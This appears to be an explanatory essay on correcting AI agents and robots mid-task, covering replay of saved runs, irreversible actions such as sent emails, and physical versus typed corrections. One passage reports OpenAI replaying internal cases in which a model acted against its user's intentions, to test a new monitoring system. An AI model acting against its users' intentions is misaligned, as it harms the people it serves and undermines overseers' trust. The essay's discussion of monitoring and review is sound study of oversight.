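*When Users Change Their Mind* tested interruptions on longer web tasks. When a user added a requirement partway through, Claude Opus 4.5 met the full request within 10 more actions in about 50% of tasks, and within 30 in 55%. Agents that adapted usually did so soon after the interruption.

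### Replaying a correction a hundred times

To test these interruptions, the researchers recorded the agent attempting each task without the extra message. They then replayed the run up to 60% of its length, inserted the message and let the agent continue from there. Of the 165 tasks, 70 failed without the message and succeeded with it, one succeeded without it and failed with it, and the other 94 had the same outcome both times. The messages contained information that the agent needed, so they were likely to help. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, because each task was run only once with the message and once without it.

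An engineer could reduce the role of chance by copying the same moment many times. Suppose a developer sees the agent preparing to merge customers and writes, "A shared email address doesn't prove that two records are duplicates." The engineer saves the agent's history, its files and a copy of the database from just before that message. The agent then continues 100 times with each of three messages, using a fresh copy every time. These results are invented:

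| Message to the agent | Runs that keep the relatives' records separate |
|---|---|
| None | 55 of 100 |
| "Please carry on" | 58 of 100 |
| The correction | 80 of 100 |

The correction raises the success rate by 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 38 points. The neutral message makes no clear difference, so the agent seems to benefit from what the developer said and not just from the interruption. With only ten continuations of each kind, the uncertainty would be about 40 points in either direction, too much to tell whether the correction had helped.

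In ordinary use, the developer sees only one run. If the agent keeps the records separate, the developer will probably credit the correction, even though the agent would have succeeded more than half the time without it.

The engineer can also look for the original mistake by rerunning the agent from earlier points without any correction. If 90 of 100 runs succeed from turn 10 but only 55 succeed from turn 11, the agent probably went wrong in between. This could help when a developer complains long after the mistake.

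A robot can't do this in the real world. Black and colleagues' 480 test runs took 28 hours of robot time, or 3.5 minutes each. At that rate, 300 continuations would take 17.5 hours, and someone would have to put the mug and laptop back each time. *BEE* gave each method only 90 runs of training data in total per real-world task. The resets would also be inexact. The mug might start two millimetres further left, and small differences like this can grow as the robot moves. The closest equivalent in *ROVE* is to start some runs partway through a task, which gives the robot more practice with the later stages but doesn't recreate a particular moment.

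OpenAI has used replay to test its safeguards. It reran a small set of internal cases in which a model had acted against its user's intentions, this time with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low severity.

Replay is less reliable when a task involves something the engineer can't copy. An engineer can copy a database exactly, but not another company's website or the colleague who answers the agent's questions. A program has to stand in for them, and it may respond differently from the real ones.

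### Sent messages and spilled coffee

Replay is safe because the agent works on copies. In real use, a coding agent can reverse most of its actions exactly, for example by restoring the previous version of a file. But it can't unsend an email that a customer has read, make a published password secret again or restore records that have no backup. Robots can rarely reverse anything exactly, but they can often repair the damage well enough. An arm can pick up a cup it knocked over, but it can't repair a laptop that the coffee spilled into.

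A language agent takes few irreversible actions, but they can do serious harm and come with no physical warning. A person can see a robot moving a mug toward a laptop before the mug spills, whereas an email sends just as quickly to every customer as to one colleague.

The agent's ability to wait is especially useful when an action is irreversible. The company's 1,000 agents would propose one irreversible action every 2.5 seconds if 0.8% of their tool calls were irreversible, as appeared to be the case in Anthropic's sample. Four reviewers could check these actions at ten seconds each, while checking every call would take 500 reviewers. Something else would still have to identify the irreversible actions reliably.

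Engineers can also make some actions reversible. A database can hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, and an email system can hold messages for ten minutes before sending them. A robotics engineer can put a lid on the mug but can't delay the effect of dropping it.

### Pushing, steering and typing

Physical corrections have to pass through the robot's body, and its joint controllers normally resist a push. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes an arm that yields to gentle pressure while its policy keeps running, so a person can adjust a movement slightly without taking over the whole task. A second policy learns these adjustments, using force measurements, and adds them to the original policy's actions. This improved success rates by more than 50% on two tasks, flipping a book and fitting a belt, and worked better than retraining the original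 policy.

Remote control creates a different problem, because the person and the robot have different bodies. In Welte and Rayyes' survey, models of the human hand typically have 20 to 25 independent movements, while the commercial robot hands have 2 to 20 that are independently driven, so some of the operator's finger movements have no equivalent. Welte and Rayyes also consider it crucial for the operator to feel what the robot is touching, but found little recent research on this.

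The humanoid in *ROVE* takes commands for 50 separate movements of its body and hands. When a supervisor sees a problem, the robot pauses while the operator matches its pose as closely as possible. The controller then smooths the remaining difference so that the robot doesn't jerk when the operator takes over. The operator must also stay within the limits of the robot's joints, which may rule out the most natural way to recover.

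A developer who corrects a coding agent by typing a command has none of these problems. The command has the same effect whether the developer or the agent enters it, and it is easy to record exactly.

However, the developer and the agent may work differently. A developer might fix the customer records by clicking through a graphical database program that the agent can't use, so the agent can learn from the result but can't copy the clicks. Or the developer might type only the command, whereas the agent normally reasons in writing first. The missing reasoning matters, since Zeng and colleagues' students learned more from explanations than from correct actions.

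One model's actions can also be unnatural for another, as when a small student model can't fully copy its teacher. The form of a correction can matter too. In Wu and colleagues' tests, models did slightly better when a correction was written in their own voice and inserted into their reasoning than when it came as a separate user message. This is a much smaller obstacle than a missing finger, and engineers can often reduce it by rewriting the correction.

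### Faster robots and simulated bodies

Vision-language-action models take instructions in words, as language agents do, but have to keep a robot's body moving while they compute. Better engineering can reduce this difficulty, though it does not make the robot's supervisor any faster. In *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025), a robot running a model with billions of parameters caught a falling pen in all ten attempts. It reacted about as quickly as people, who usually could not catch a pen until it had fallen at least 30 cm, which takes about a quarter of a second. The task was very easy to learn, so the result is mainly evidence of speed.

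Training in a simulator gives robots much of the freedom that language agents have. An engineer can save a simulated arm in the middle of a movement, continue from that point 100 times with and without a push, and break nothing. But the results apply to the real arm only if the simulator is accurate in the respects that matter. In the standard simulated tasks, little moves unless the robot moves it, so a policy could do well even if it reacted too slowly for the real world. Black and colleagues therefore built 12 new tasks with fast-moving objects. Simulated tests of human supervision have the same weakness. Liang and colleagues note that people's takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in driving simulators.

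Language agents can also work on systems where delay causes harm. Suppose a coding agent is repairing an online shop's payment system during a failure. The shop loses sales while the agent waits for approval, but a hasty repair could charge customers twice. An engineer can test the repair on a copy of the software, but the test won't include the real customers who are trying to pay.
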